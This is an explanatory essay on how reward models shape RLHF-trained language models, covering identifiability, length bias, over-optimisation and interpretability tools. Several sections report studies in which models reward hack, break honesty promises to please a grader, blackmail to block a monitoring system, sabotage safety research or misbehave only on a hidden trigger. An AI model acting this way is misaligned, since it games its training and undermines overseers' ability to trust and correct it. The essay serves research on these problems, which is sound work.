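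The most important objection for current language models is that they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike a robot that collects rubbish, they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner acknowledged in his essay that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted the point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

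Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this directly. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then give both copies a task they can complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

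The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, and one that acted from fixed habits would have broken its promise at similar rates in both cases. The late version behaved much like the approval-seeker, and the early one much less so.

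The result shows that an approval-seeking motive can grow during ordinary reinforcement learning, but the evidence comes from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied from task to task. The documents described a grader for tasks with checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to a reward model trained on human preferences. It also doesn't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, since the definition includes a model that pleases its grader to achieve something else.

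The experiment also shows that Leike and colleagues' argument is limited even for an approval-seeker. The two copies of the late version had the same reinforcement learning with the same rewards, and differed only in what they later learned about the grader. That difference changed the rate of broken promises by 78 percentage points. To predict an approval-seeker's behaviour, we need to know what it believes about the reward, and those beliefs may be wrong.

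### The same rewards with a different framing

Other experiments kept the rewarded behaviour the same and changed how training presented it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known of these in November 2025. They trained language models on coding tasks with loopholes that let the models earn reward by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, recount that the models went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to cheating on code, including reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

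Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. They then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law to gain a larger role.

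Models that learned to cheat under ordinary instructions became clearly more misaligned. In other runs, where the instructions added that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case", models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The same tests rewarded the same tricks in both groups, so someone who studied only the reward would have found no difference between them. Adding such an instruction is called inoculation prompting. Its effect may not be universal, since Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

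Bhalla and colleagues offer an explanation based on the formula for the best policy. An instruction that permits cheating raises the starting probability of cheating, so training has less to change. The model can learn to cheat in response to the instruction instead of learning cheating as a general trait. A model that cheats because the user allowed it could still be the helper among the three assistants.

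Jose and Stastny then tried to change the framing before the coding training, by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. They then trained it on the coding problems without the special instruction. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. In this experiment, the model's stated view of reward hacking poorly predicted what it would learn from the reward.

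Inoculation prompting may also hide bad motives instead of preventing them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour with instructions that made the behaviour acceptable. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled those instructions, even if it meant the opposite. The models learned from fixed examples rather than through reinforcement learning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the examples came from the model's own output.

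Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model never gave a harmful or otherwise misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Such an agent has no single motivation that holds in every situation, and an investigator who never mentioned fish would not find the dangerous one.

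### How much a fully understood reward model would reveal

If researchers could read a reward model as easily as the thermostat's rule, they would know what training had pushed the agent towards and could compare it with what people wanted. If they also knew the starting model and the strength of the KL penalty, they could estimate how the agent behaves on prompts like those in training. They could also rule out any motive that would have greatly reduced the agent's reward on those prompts, such as a general desire to insult users.

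Even researchers who fully understood a reward model could not use it alone to tell apart an agent that wants to help, one that seeks approval and one that follows habit, because all three fit the reward equally well. The reward model would explain much of an agent's behaviour in familiar situations but would only narrow down its motives in new ones. To narrow them down further, researchers would need to know how the agent started out, what else it had trained on, how training framed the rewarded behaviour and what the agent believes about its grader. They could also test the agent in situations where the possible motives lead to different actions, or look for the motive in its internal activity.

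Some of this may be predictable. Brown and Young built a simple model of how an agent's preferences change over successive stages of training. It predicted the maze agents' choices between new objects with good accuracy, and it worked for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. But it relied on the whole training history, and nobody has shown that such a method works for large language models.

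An agent's motivations can differ from what it was rewarded for even without a learned reward model. The maze agents' reward fitted on one line, and ordinary tests determined the coding models' reward. A person giving rewards live would be just as unsure what the agent had learned from them. Replacing a simple rule with a learned reward model also makes it harder for people to tell what the agent is being rewarded for.

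## Why a learned reward is hard to explain

Someone who has read the thermostat's one-line rule can see everything that goes into its reward, explain any reward it has received, and work out its reward at a temperature that has never come up. With a learned reward model, a person may be able to do only one of these things.

### Seeing, explaining and predicting

A reward model's parameters are often easy to see, but their values don't show what each parameter is for. Some developers publish their reward models, so anyone with a suitable computer can download one, view its billions of parameters and calculate the score of any reply.

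Explaining a score means identifying which features of the reply produced it. Suppose a reply about antibiotics scores 1.3, and someone suggests that its accuracy added 1.0 and its polite opening added 0.3. That explanation may sound sensible, but it is a claim about the network, and it would be wrong if the reply still scored 1.3 without the polite opening.

Predicting scores means knowing in advance which kinds of reply will score well, including kinds that nobody has tried. Running the network gives the score of any single reply, but only if someone thinks to submit it. Prediction doesn't always require an explanation. A person who notices that longer replies in a sample score higher can forecast many scores without looking at the network's parameters, although the forecasts may fail on replies unlike those in the sample. Prediction matters most for understanding what training will do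 to an agent, because the agent will write replies that nobody has seen yet.

### Where the opacity comes from

A reward model combines many criteria into one number, so an accurate but curt reply and a vague but warm one can get the same score. The number also combines different people's preferences. If 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The difference would be the same if every rater chose A 60% of the time. Lambert and colleagues trace this problem to the history of reinforcement learning, which developed around tasks with a clear idea of success, such as using the least energy. They argue that it is poorly suited to reducing many people's desires to a single function.

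Raters' reasons are also missing from the data. A stored comparison usually contains a prompt, the reply the rater chose and the reply the rater rejected. The record looks the same whether the rater rejected a reply because it invented a fact, sounded condescending or was less neatly formatted. Developers could ask for written reasons, but writing one takes much longer than choosing between two clips or replies, which would make comparisons more expensive to collect. Without the reasons, training can use any feature that separates the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

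The network that learns from these choices contains no written rule. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write out how its last layer turns the language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers z₁ to zₙ, into a score. The layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

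The last step in computing a reward is simple arithmetic, but the result is hard to explain because nobody has labelled the numbers that go into it. A single number might depend partly on politeness, partly on bullet points and partly on the topic. Duan and colleagues call these features dense and "black-box", and argue that they make reward models prone to relying on superficial cues such as length, phrasing and style.

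Some of a reward model's tendencies come from the language model it was built on rather than from the raters. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model that already associates some words and ideas more strongly than others. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

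Across 27 positively worded questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities Gemma and Llama gave these words before reward-model training. They then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and found the difference "surprisingly durable". No one could have predicted this difference from the comparisons alone, because both families were trained on the same ones.

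Base models appear to have a similar influence on finished agents. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* examined how agents balance honesty against kindness when, for example, a friend asks about a bad cake. It compared eight agents, trained using every combination of two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The base model appeared to affect the balance more than the feedback or the method did.

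### Different rewards that fit the same comparisons

Even a person who could read a reward model perfectly would face another problem, because the comparisons don't determine a single reward. The formula that turns scores into predicted choices uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt. Suppose we add an amount f to every score, where f can be different for each prompt x:

new score = r(x, reply) + f(x)

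For replies A and B to the same prompt, the difference is

(r(x, A) + f(x)) − (r(x, B) + f(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same amount to the reward for every reply to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, because the amount cancels when two replies are compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this and also shows that the best policy under a KL penalty stays the same. We could add 100 to the reward for every reply to a medical question and subtract 5 from the reward for every reply to a request for a poem, and a perfectly trained agent would behave exactly as before.

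The added amount can still mislead someone reading the scores. A poor medical reply could score 101 and an excellent poem −3, which may make it look as though training favours medicine over poetry.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows how much of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. The paper calls a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well. In tasks with many steps, one source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing which behaviour is best.

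Ambiguity in a learned reward can be harmless for training but still matter for explanation. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when every compatible reward leads to the same result. For example, a robot three steps from a door might get 9 points for reaching it and nothing on the way, or it might get 3 points for each step towards the door and lose 3 for each step back. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, every complete trip to the door earns 9 points under both rewards. Raters who compared only complete trips could not tell the two rewards apart, and the robot's best route is the same under both. But someone who read the first reward would conclude that training rewards arrival, and someone who read the second would conclude that it rewards walking.

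Skalse and colleagues also showed that raters who make mistakes can reveal more than raters who never do. If every rater chooses A over B, we learn that A's score is higher but not by how much. If raters choose A 73% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 1 between the scores. They proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering every possible piece of behaviour however short, would determine the reward exactly for everything that can actually happen. The proof assumes that raters make mistakes at exactly the rates the formula predicts, which real raters do not. It also requires comparisons covering all possible behaviour, and in RLHF raters see only a tiny part of what an agent could do.

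### When the correct answer is always longer

Suppose a developer collects comparisons of answers to factual questions. In every pair, one answer is correct and 200 words long, and the other is wrong and 100 words long. This could easily happen if the starting model explained itself at length only when it knew the answer. Two reward functions fit the data:

- "Reward correctness" gives a correct answer 2 and a wrong answer 0.
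- "Reward length" gives an answer its number of words divided by 50, minus 2.

If two reward functions both give a correct 200-word answer a score of 2 and a wrong 100-word answer a score of 0, both predict that a rater will choose the correct answer 88% of the time. They therefore receive the same penalty in training, however often raters actually choose it. A million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between the two functions.

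Now suppose the agent writes two new answers, a correct one of 50 words and a wrong one of 400 words. "Reward correctness" gives the correct answer 2 and the wrong answer 0. "Reward length" gives them −1 and 6. The first function predicts that a rater will choose the correct answer 88% of the time, and the second predicts that a rater will almost always choose the wrong one.

Any blend of the two functions fits the original data just as well, so a reward model could mostly reward correctness and still partly reward length. In this example, the model ranks the long wrong answer above the short correct one if length has more than about 22% of the weight.

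*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes a similar danger when developers judge a reward by watching an agent trained on it. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

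They therefore proposed a way to compare two reward functions directly. It first removes differences that come only from potential shaping, and then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 when they are exact opposites. It depends on the situations used for the comparison. "Reward correctness" and "reward length" have a correlation of 1 on the original answers, so their distance is 0, but on an equal mix of short correct, long correct, short wrong and long wrong answers, their correlation is 0 and their distance is about 0.71. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend using a broad range of plausible situations. They also note that outside benchmarks there is rarely a true reward to compare with.

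A few comparisons between short correct answers and long wrong ones would separate length from correctness in this example, but the developer has to know that length is the problem. Real answers differ in thousands of ways, and any of these differences could correlate with quality in the data. When the comparisons don't separate two features, the learned reward depends on which one the network learns more easily. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they went beyond their training data.

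Length bias is a real problem in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal (2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer replies. A reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models trained on sample answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that newer reward models still show rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score. Some correlation is reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete. Even a known bias can be hard to remove, however. A correction meant to remove this one raised one of the correlations from 0.37 to 0.44.

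### Why training finds the disagreement

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, including replies that score well only by mistake. A reward model that is wrong about a few unusual replies can therefore do more damage than it would if agents wrote replies at random.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. Before training, the agent writes a good reply 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading feature. If only the bad reply has this feature, and has it fully, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the rare bad reply scores highest.

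We can use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to calculate what a perfectly trained agent would do. A smaller penalty coefficient, β, allows more optimisation.

| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Mediocre reply | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Bad reply | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

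With moderate optimisation, the agent mostly moves from the mediocre reply to the good one, and quality improves. With much more optimisation, it settles on the bad reply. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline in quality. Checking the reward model on the agent's original replies wouldn't reveal much, because it ranks the two common replies correctly and the bad one is rare.

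Fast, cheap scoring makes RLHF practical, but it also makes this problem worse. A reward model can score millions of replies that nobody reads, so a developer can keep training long after the agent has left the range of behaviour that raters compared. This gives the agent time to find and exploit the reward model's errors, as the Pong agents did when they learned to play endless rallies.

### How over-optimisation grows

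Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised an agent against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

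The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the agent and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the agent. The coefficient a sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The gold score starts at 0 for the untrained agent.

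The curve peaks where its slope, a − b × ln d − b, equals zero. That gives

d at the peak = e^(a/b − 1)

With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55. The score falls to 0.88 at d = 15 and is almost back to its starting value of 0 at d = 20, even though the proxy score may be higher than ever.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the agent could move further before its gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. A larger agent gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the agent from moving as far but didn't improve its gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their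 training settings.

They considered two explanations for the gap between the proxy score and the true score. If the proxy's errors were simple random noise, choosing replies with high proxy scores would partly select for errors that raised the score, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score. Under their assumptions, however, noise alone could not make the true score fall. They attributed the fall mainly to the agent producing replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy could learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, even though it stops being true for very long answers. They had seen agents produce such answers in other experiments.

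The formula also suggests why fresh comparisons help. If developers split training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by b × d × ln k. In the illustrative example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 3.5. Gao and colleagues derived this result from simplifying assumptions and did not test it, and the formula must fail if the rounds become too short.

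### What later research adds

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the largest achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

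Optimisation can be thought of as choosing the best item from a list of random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. A hundred times as many draws therefore increase the best one's distance above average by only about half. More comparisons let a reward model choose well from a longer list, but each addition helps less.

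Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the peak gold scores closely. Over that range the data grew 500-fold, but ln M only about doubled, from 6.4 to 12.6. According to the rule, a developer who collects 500 times as many comparisons before training can therefore safely let the agent move only about twice as far in KL divergence, for an improvement about 1.4 times as large.

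The rule assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing what the agent will write, so it doesn't cover methods that collect new comparisons as the agent changes. The experiments involved selecting or reweighting existing replies from a fixed model, not training agents, and they used no human raters.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model can be inaccurate without causing any decline in quality. If every score is 5 points too high, for example, the ranking of replies is still perfect. The effect of the errors depends on whether they favour replies that optimisation can find. As optimisation continues, quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer can't tell which will happen from the size of the average error.

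Over-optimisation also occurs outside ordinary RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that Gao and colleagues' curve fits methods that train the agent on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation both in these methods and in cases where developers pick the highest-scoring of several replies. It lists padding, flattery and made-up reasoning among the ways a reply can score higher without being better.

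### Human raters are opaque too

One objection is that a learned reward is no harder to explain than human judgement, because nobody can directly observe a rater's reasoning either. Gleave and colleagues themselves note that, for complex tasks, "users may not even be able to introspect on" their real reward functions. A rater who says a reply was clearer may sincerely believe it and still have chosen the reply for its length.

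Raters also often disagree. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, where random choices would give 50%. In the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Anthropic reported only about 63% agreement between its researchers and the raters for its helpful and harmless assistant.

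This level of disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict a rater's choice. Suppose raters have the same preferences and differ only by chance. If each has a probability p of choosing the better reply, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 73% when p is about 84%. Even a perfect reward model would then match an individual rater's choice at most about 84% of the time. If the raters actually have different values, a single score for everyone also doesn't show whose preferences it reflects.

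Raters' judgements are also biased, as the summarisation raters' preference for longer summaries showed. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may prefer longer answers because they unconsciously take length as a sign of quality or completeness, but it doesn't measure this. Raters can also be fooled by appearances. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Their own experiments treated the gold model's labels as the truth, so they could not capture errors of this kind.

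People can learn different things from a live rater, a written rule and a reward model, even though the objection is right that a learned reward doesn't replace a transparent judge with an opaque one.

| | Live rater | Written rule | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a reward | The rater can give them, but they may be wrong | The rule contains them | People must work them out |
| The same reply twice | May receive different rewards | Receives the same reward | Receives the same score if the parameters are unchanged |
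| A million test replies | Too many to judge | Easy to check | Easy to score |
| An unfamiliar reply | The rater can say it is strange or decline to judge | The rule may not fit it | It normally receives a score like any other |

A reward model is easier to experiment on than a human rater. A researcher can change one word in a reply, score it again and repeat this for thousands of words, which would be impossible with a rater who gets tired and whose standards shift during the day. Tools that examine the network's internals can go further. The main advantage of a human rater is that a developer can ask why a strange reply received a high reward, and the rater may realise that the instructions were unclear or that the reply contains a trick.

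A reward model also adds to the raters' opacity. The comparisons still lack the raters' reasons, and the network brings tendencies of its own, such as those that came from Gemma and Llama. It can also rely on a bias more heavily than the raters did. Singhal traced most of the growth in response length to reward models that were easily influenced by length biases in the comparisons.

A reward model's consistency makes it easier for researchers to test, but also lets the agent learn to exploit its mistakes. When several people score an agent's behaviour, some of their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. A fixed reward model makes the same mistake every time the agent writes the same kind of reply, so each round of training pushes the agent further in the wrong direction.

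## Reading a reward model

Researchers can look inside a reward model, change the replies it scores, or study the comparisons it learned from. Developers can also design the network so that its scores are easier to read.

### Splitting a score into parts

The last step in computing a reward is a weighted sum, so a score is unusually easy to take apart. Most reward models for text are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the result. Every component adds its output to the list, so the final list is a sum of all their outputs. Multiplying each output by the final weights gives that component's contribution:

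score = contribution of the input text + contributions of all attention components and MLPs + a constant

The contributions add up exactly, provided we treat a rescaling step near the end as part of the weights.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents free software that does this for open reward models. The job is simpler than for a language model because a reward model usually outputs a single score, while a language model outputs a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible next pieces of text. Nadaf tested two reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on about 695 pairs of replies from the RewardBench benchmark. Each pair has a better reply and a worse one. The first model, Skywork, produces a single score in the ordinary way, and the second, ArmoRM, combines 19 separate scores.

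Applying the final weights partway through the network shows how far a preference has formed by then. In Skywork, on average, the gap between the two replies reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of comparison, and the point varied much more from pair to pair.

In both models, the last MLP also made one of the ten largest contributions in at least 192 of every 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. These results suggest that the models score replies in their last few layers.

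### Why a large contribution may not be a cause

Nadaf checked this with activation patching, which runs the reward model on the better reply but replaces one component's output with its output for the worse reply. All later components then run with this replacement in place. If the score changes a lot, that component was important to the result.

Each model has 64 components that the software can swap. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects when their outputs were swapped. The rank correlation between contribution and effect, which would be close to 1 if the two rankings largely agreed, averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, but swapping its output had almost no effect. The first MLP's contribution was unremarkable, but swapping its output changed the score by 30.31 points.

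An imaginary network with three components shows how this can happen:

- Component A records whether a reply is polite. The final weights ignore this record, so A contributes 0 points.
- Component B reads the record and adds 4 points if the reply is polite.
- Component C is a backup. If a polite reply has received fewer than 4 points, C adds the rest.

A polite reply scores 4, and all 4 points come from B. If we remove B, the score stays the same because C adds the 4 points instead. A adds no points itself, but removing it lowers the score to 0 because B and C use its record of politeness.

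Nadaf similarly explains the results by saying that late components can make up for one another, but nothing can replace information that the early ones fail to pass on. This can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no component comes after it to make up for a change. That MLP may have contributed nearly the same amount to both replies, in which case swapping its output would make little difference.

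The evidence is thin because Nadaf patched every component for only three pairs per model. The two average correlations therefore rest on three pairs each, not 695, and the individual results ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. Patching took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for splitting a score. It can also put the network into a state that no real reply would produce, since it mixes activity from two replies. The paper, a preprint by a single researcher, gives good reason not to treat a contribution as a cause, but it doesn't establish how often the two differ.

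Nadaf also tried pushing the network towards particular concepts. The software takes the average difference in internal activity between replies with and without a quality, such as confidence, and adds it to the network's activity as it scores a reply. In Skywork, pushing towards confidence raised the score, but so did pushing towards hedging, nearly its opposite. Pushing towards verbosity raised it too, although longer replies tended to score lower in a separate test of three pairs. These average differences may therefore share something besides the qualities they are named after.

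### Looking for features

A whole component is a crude unit of explanation, because it may help to judge many qualities at once. A sparse autoencoder divides the activity more finely. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the reward model's activity as a sum of features, using only a few at a time:

activity ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ

Each f is a fixed pattern of activity, and each z measures how strongly that pattern is present. Most z values are zero for any given text. Researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common.

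Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, and then a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. To find the relevant features, they added up each one's activity on the chosen replies (h⁺) and on the rejected ones (h⁻):

feature score = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

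C is the average total activity of a feature, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with an activity of 300 on chosen replies and 100 on rejected ones scores 200/500, or 0.4. A rare feature with activities of 3 and 1 has the same 3-to-1 ratio but scores only about 0.02.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated each of the highest-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, based on texts that activated the feature. To check these ratings, people rated 500 randomly chosen features in the same way. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 features that GPT-4o rated 5.

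The names can still be hard to interpret. The highest-ranked feature scored 0.59, and GPT-4o linked it to content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. According to the formula, a positive score means the feature is more active in the chosen replies, which should be the safer ones. Either the score is missing a minus sign, or the feature responds to harmful subjects in general, including in replies that refuse to help.

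To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the comparisons that taught safety most strongly. They reversed the preferred reply in a small share of these and trained new reward models, which did much worse on safety but only slightly worse on ordinary chat. Removing the comparisons that ranked lowest for safety improved the models. The features therefore identify training data that matters for safety. But the experiment changed the data, not the features, so it can't show that the original reward model used those features to calculate its scores.

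*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2025) avoids this problem by making the features part of the reward model. Its design, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, passes their activity through a sparse autoencoder, and calculates the score as a weighted sum of the features. Since no later layer can compensate, changing a feature's weight shifts the score by a predictable amount, and only for replies that activate the feature.

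Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. The scores of good replies to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores hardly changed. The feature therefore affects the score, and a developer can adjust its weight without retraining the model.

People still have to work out what each feature responds to. GPT-4o labeled one negatively weighted feature "harmful actions and advice", and the texts that activated it included instructions for deleting evidence of hacking. It labeled a positively weighted feature "ethical considerations". One text that activated this feature warned readers never to ask for sensitive information by email, but another was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to that stock phrase, an agent could earn some of the reward attributed to ethics just by ending replies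 politely.

A full explanation of a score can also be long. The largest version of SARM has 65,536 features and allows 192 of them to be active at once, so a single score can be a sum of 192 contributions. That is far fewer than the network's billions of parameters, but still a lot for a person to check.

### Editing the reply

Researchers can also test whether a quality of a reply affects its score by changing only that quality and scoring the new version. This works even if the developer keeps the reward model's parameters secret, as long as outsiders can submit replies for scoring.

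Changing only one quality of a reply is hard, because making it more polite, for example, usually makes it longer too. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 method called RATE, which deals with part of this problem by rewriting a reply twice, first to change the quality and then to change it back. Researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any other changes the rewriting model makes to both versions largely cancel out.

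Researchers also have to choose which qualities to test. Earlier methods often used a fixed list, which could omit the qualities that affect the reward model's scores. He et al. instead trained a language model, the explainer, to suggest explanations. Given two replies with different scores, it suggests a behaviour that might explain the higher score, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

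The explainer first learned from explanations that GPT-4o wrote. He and colleagues then used the two-way test to sort the explainer's own suggestions and trained it to prefer those that passed. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of replies, with three explanations for each pair.

For a reward model built on Llama 3, the best explainer passed both halves of the test 48.4% of the time. GPT-4o passed 35.6% of the time, and an earlier method that used a fixed list of qualities passed 21.1%. For two other reward models, the best explainers passed 41.4% and 45.3% of the time. Training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. The editing model may have caused some of these failures by changing something else in the reply or by not changing enough.

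The explanations were much better for prediction. For the Llama-based reward model, the best explainer's explanations correctly indicated which of the two replies had scored higher 91.6% of the time, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o's. An explanation can predict scores by naming something that only correlates with high scores, so a developer who acted on such an explanation might remove the wrong thing and leave the reward unchanged.

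He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for bad habits in RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model. From 50 pairs of replies, they identified six ways a reply might score higher without being better:

- padding it with repetition
- using more polished or technical wording
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding related topics the user did not ask about
- sounding more certain or urgent
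- giving precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

For example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and a good answer is "around 70%". An edited version adds that the writer is roughly 80–90% confident in the estimate. Nothing in the question supports that confidence range, though it makes the answer sound careful.

He and colleagues then tried to correct these habits. They added one of the habits to each rejected reply in a set of ordinary comparisons and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better reply. On a benchmark for resisting reward hacking, RM-Mistral's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same number of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2, so adding the habits accounts for only about 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain. Adding them helped more on a separate test of bias, where the score rose from 69.0 to 74.5, compared with 70.1 after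 ordinary training. On a test of general judgement, the score fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.2.

### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

The reward model may also respond strongly to something that doesn't appear in any of the replies researchers examine. They can look for this, without guessing in advance what it is, by scoring a huge number of possible replies and reading those ranked highest and lowest. Christian and colleagues did this with one-word answers and found that one reward model scored "Love" highest and another "Freedom".

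Scoring every possible answer with a reward model is practical only if the answers are very short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible answers of one token, 2.5 billion of two and 125 trillion of three. Scores for very short answers may also be a poor guide to how the reward model scores whole paragraphs, which are closer to what it was trained to judge.

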